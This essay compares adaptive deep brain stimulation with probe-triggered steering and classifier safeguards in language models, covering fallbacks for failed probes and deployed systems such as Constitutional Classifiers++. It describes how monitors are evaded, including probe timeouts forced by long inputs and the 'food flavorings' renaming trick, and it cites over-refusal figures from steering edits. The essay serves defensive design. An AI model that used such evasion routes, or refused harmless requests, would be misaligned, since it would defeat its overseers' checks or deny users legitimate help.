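| Limits on output | One tested strength | One tested strength | Maximum strength, rate of change and duration |
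| Fallback for a failed sensor | Not needed | Needed | Needed, also in the middle of a reply |
| Testing | One edited model | Edited model, unedited model and trigger | Also changes of strength and sensor faults during a reply |

A fixed edit meets most of these demands because it has no sensor, which makes it predictable but not necessarily good. The FDA also expects manufacturers to show that a device meets its users' needs, and a chatbot that consistently refuses half of all harmless questions would not meet them.

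### Why continuous stimulation remains the default

Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend that continuous DBS remain the default for patients who have no reliable control signal. Their reasons include problems seen in the trials: some patients have no usable beta signal, artefacts can make the device misread the signal, and about a third of those enrolled in ADAPT-PD never got a workable adaptive setting. Beta power also changes with medication and as the disease progresses, so clinicians have to review the thresholds periodically. Specialists have not agreed how strong a beta signal must be to count as reliable.

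Koeglsperger and colleagues base their recommendation on the patient's signal, not on symptoms. They would still offer adaptive DBS to a patient with tremor if the signal is stable, even though beta power is a poor guide to tremor. They advise waiting at least a month after surgery before starting it so that the signal can recover.

Continuous DBS works as a default because large, long-term studies support it as an effective treatment. A patient whose device reverts to it loses only the extra benefit of adaptation. Other implants need different fallbacks. According to Marks and colleagues, the RNS System suspends stimulation after a critical fault, such as a nearly empty battery. A spinal cord stimulator for pain may instead hold the last setting that worked. Each of these fallback states is acceptable without a working sensor.

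### When the probe is missing, stale or uncertain

If a language model's probe fails, the system can run the model unedited, apply a fixed edit to everything, or stop. Running it unedited is acceptable if the model already meets the developer's safety standard and the edit only adds a margin of safety. If the developer would not have released the model without the intervention, the system must use one of the other two options.

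Editing everything is the closest equivalent of continuous DBS, but only if the developer has tested that fixed edit separately. Many triggered edits are too strong to leave on. In PatchBench, for example, the refusal vector left Gemma 3 4B answering only 28% of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. Stopping is the safest response to a suspected request for a weapon, but it may be harmful if the user is in distress or an agent is halfway through changing a database.

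Losing the probe can also make a fixed edit the right choice when it would be a poor one in normal operation. In the earlier example with 100 risky requests in a million, a fixed edit was better than a triggered one only if a harm was worse than about 330,000 unnecessary edits. Without the probe, the alternative is no edit, and the break-even point falls to about 17,000.

A missing probe is the easiest of these faults to detect, but its effect may depend on how the trigger is written. In most programming languages, the test "is the score above 0.5?" returns false when the score is not a valid number, so a trigger that uses this test does nothing when its probe breaks. If the rule is instead "edit unless the score is 0.5 or below", the same fault turns the edit on. In a closed loop, an invalid score would also make the edit's strength invalid, and the edit would corrupt everything the later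 layers compute. The controller therefore needs to check each reading before using it. If a reading is invalid, the controller could keep its last good strength for a few tokens and then switch to a tested fixed setting.

A stale probe is more dangerous than a missing one because it still produces plausible scores. Marks and colleagues recommend entrance criteria, which a device must meet before its automatic mode starts, and exit criteria, which switch it to its fallback. A developer could treat every model update as meeting the exit criteria. The probe would then count as missing until it had passed a check on stored prompts and the developer had reset the threshold if necessary.

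Marks and colleagues also suggest separating the part of a device that uses AI from the part that enforces limits and fallbacks, so that engineers can update one without recertifying the other. They report that no second-generation insulin-dosing systems exist because a new version of the algorithm needs the same clinical evidence as the original. For a language model, the separation would mean keeping the cap on the intervention's strength and the fallback rule in simple code outside the model, where retraining can't change them.

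Uncertainty is harder to define. A score close to the threshold is an obvious case, and a system can refer the input to a larger model, as in Google's cascade. But a linear probe can also give an extreme score to an input unlike anything in its training data. Marks and colleagues advise makers of spinal cord stimulators, who face a similar problem, to consider physically impossible readings, such as a nerve response with a negative amplitude. A steering system could check whether an activation's length, or its distance from the training examples, is within the normal range. After a failed check, the system should require a run of good readings before it relies on the probe again, or it may switch back and forth between modes.

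Attackers can exploit fallbacks. If the system carries on without intervening when the probe fails, an attacker has a reason to make it fail, perhaps with an input so long that the probe times out. If the system stops instead, the same attack could shut out ordinary users. Applying the fallback only to the affected conversation limits the damage in both cases.

### A mild floor with a stronger response above it

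A developer can combine the designs by leaving a mild fixed edit on all the time and adding a stronger response when a probe fires, much as some adaptive stimulators never drop below a minimum current.

Suppose a million requests include 100 risky ones, and the probe catches 95 of them. The strong response prevents 80% of the harms when triggered, and the mild edit prevents 20% of the rest. The table shows how many of the 100 harms each design prevents with this probe, with a stale probe that catches only 50 risky requests, and with no probe.

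| Probe | Trigger alone | Mild edit alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 76 | 20 | 77 |
| Stale | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Missing | 0 | 20 | 20 |

While the probe works, the floor prevents only one more harm per million requests, and it alters the replies to all 999,900 harmless ones. It is mainly useful as a backup in case the probe fails, so it must barely degrade ordinary users' replies. That may be possible. By Taimeskhanov and colleagues' formula for small strengths, an edit at a quarter of the strength should do about a sixteenth of the damage. But an edit that weak may also have hardly any effect. A developer has to test the floor without the trigger, because a floor that did nothing would barely change the results of tests on the combined system.

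The floor also changes what the probe reads. If both act on the same layer and the probe reads the edited activation, the floor adds the same amount to every raw score:

new score = w · h + b + strength × (w · v).

With a strength of 0.5 and w · v = −2, every score falls by 1. In the earlier bell-curve example, a shift of this size raised the miss rate from 5% to 26%. The developer can avoid this by setting the threshold with the floor switched on.

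The two layers protect against different failures, but not all of them.

| Failure | Mild fixed edit | Triggered response |
|---|---|---|
| Probe misses a request or stops working | Still acts | Fails |
| Request needs a stronger edit | Too weak | Acts if the probe fires |
| Harm that the probe never learned to detect | May help if the harm is related to the edit's target | Probably fails |
| Model update moves the relevant directions | May weaken | May weaken |
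| Software fault disables all edits | Fails | Fails if it is also an edit |
| Attacker searches for wording that beats the whole system | May fail | May fail |

The figures above are optimistic because the mild edit may work less well on requests that the probe misses. If the edit prevented only 4% of the harms from those requests, the combined system with a stale probe would prevent 42 harms instead of 50. Fitting the probe and the vector to the same examples probably makes these shared failures more likely. A different kind of response in the upper layer, such as a separate classifier that can block the reply, would make some of them less likely.

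### What probes set off in deployed systems

Anthropic has described a system of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5, intended to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the design that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, present, a linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a second model, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange too. The system then combines the two raw scores:

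final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × second classifier.

When the probe fires, the system runs a second check and refuses the request if the final score is too high. It does not apply a steering edit.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic for a month in shadow mode, which normally means it scores exchanges without acting on them. The probe referred about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would fire on about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. The probe's threshold can be so low because more than 99% of its firings would have no visible effect. The 0.05% doesn't separate harmless requests from harmful ones, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

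The probe and the second classifier also have somewhat different weaknesses. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. But on about 7,000 stored exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with the small external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, and used less compute. This is good evidence for building layers that work in different ways.

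Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break the full system, and none of their attacks got detailed answers to all eight target questions. An earlier system without a probe had two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, but these are too few vulnerabilities to show which system was more robust. The new system's clearer advantage was that it needed only about a fortieth of the computation.

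The previous generation of the system is an example of a sensor that measures the wrong thing. It used separate classifiers for prompts and replies, and blocked the attacks they detected (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got around it by having the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", among other tricks. The reply classifier could not detect the harm without the prompt, so the new system classifies both together.

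Google's published account is less specific about what happens after a detection. Kramár and colleagues write that when a probe's score passes the threshold, the system can run a "misuse mitigation" instead of continuing the reply. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a fast topic classifier to decide when to run a check that needs more compute.

None of these accounts reports triggered steering in a public product. Cunningham and colleagues mention feeding the classifier's signals directly into the model's word selection, but only as future work. Their paper and Google's both date from January 2026, so they don't cover what these or other companies have deployed since.

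A block may well be the better choice when the aim is to stop a dangerous answer. Bosco and Srinivasan's stock refusal did about as well as steering, and it is the same every time. But a person who tells a chatbot that they can't go on needs a careful reply, and blocking the conversation could leave them without one.
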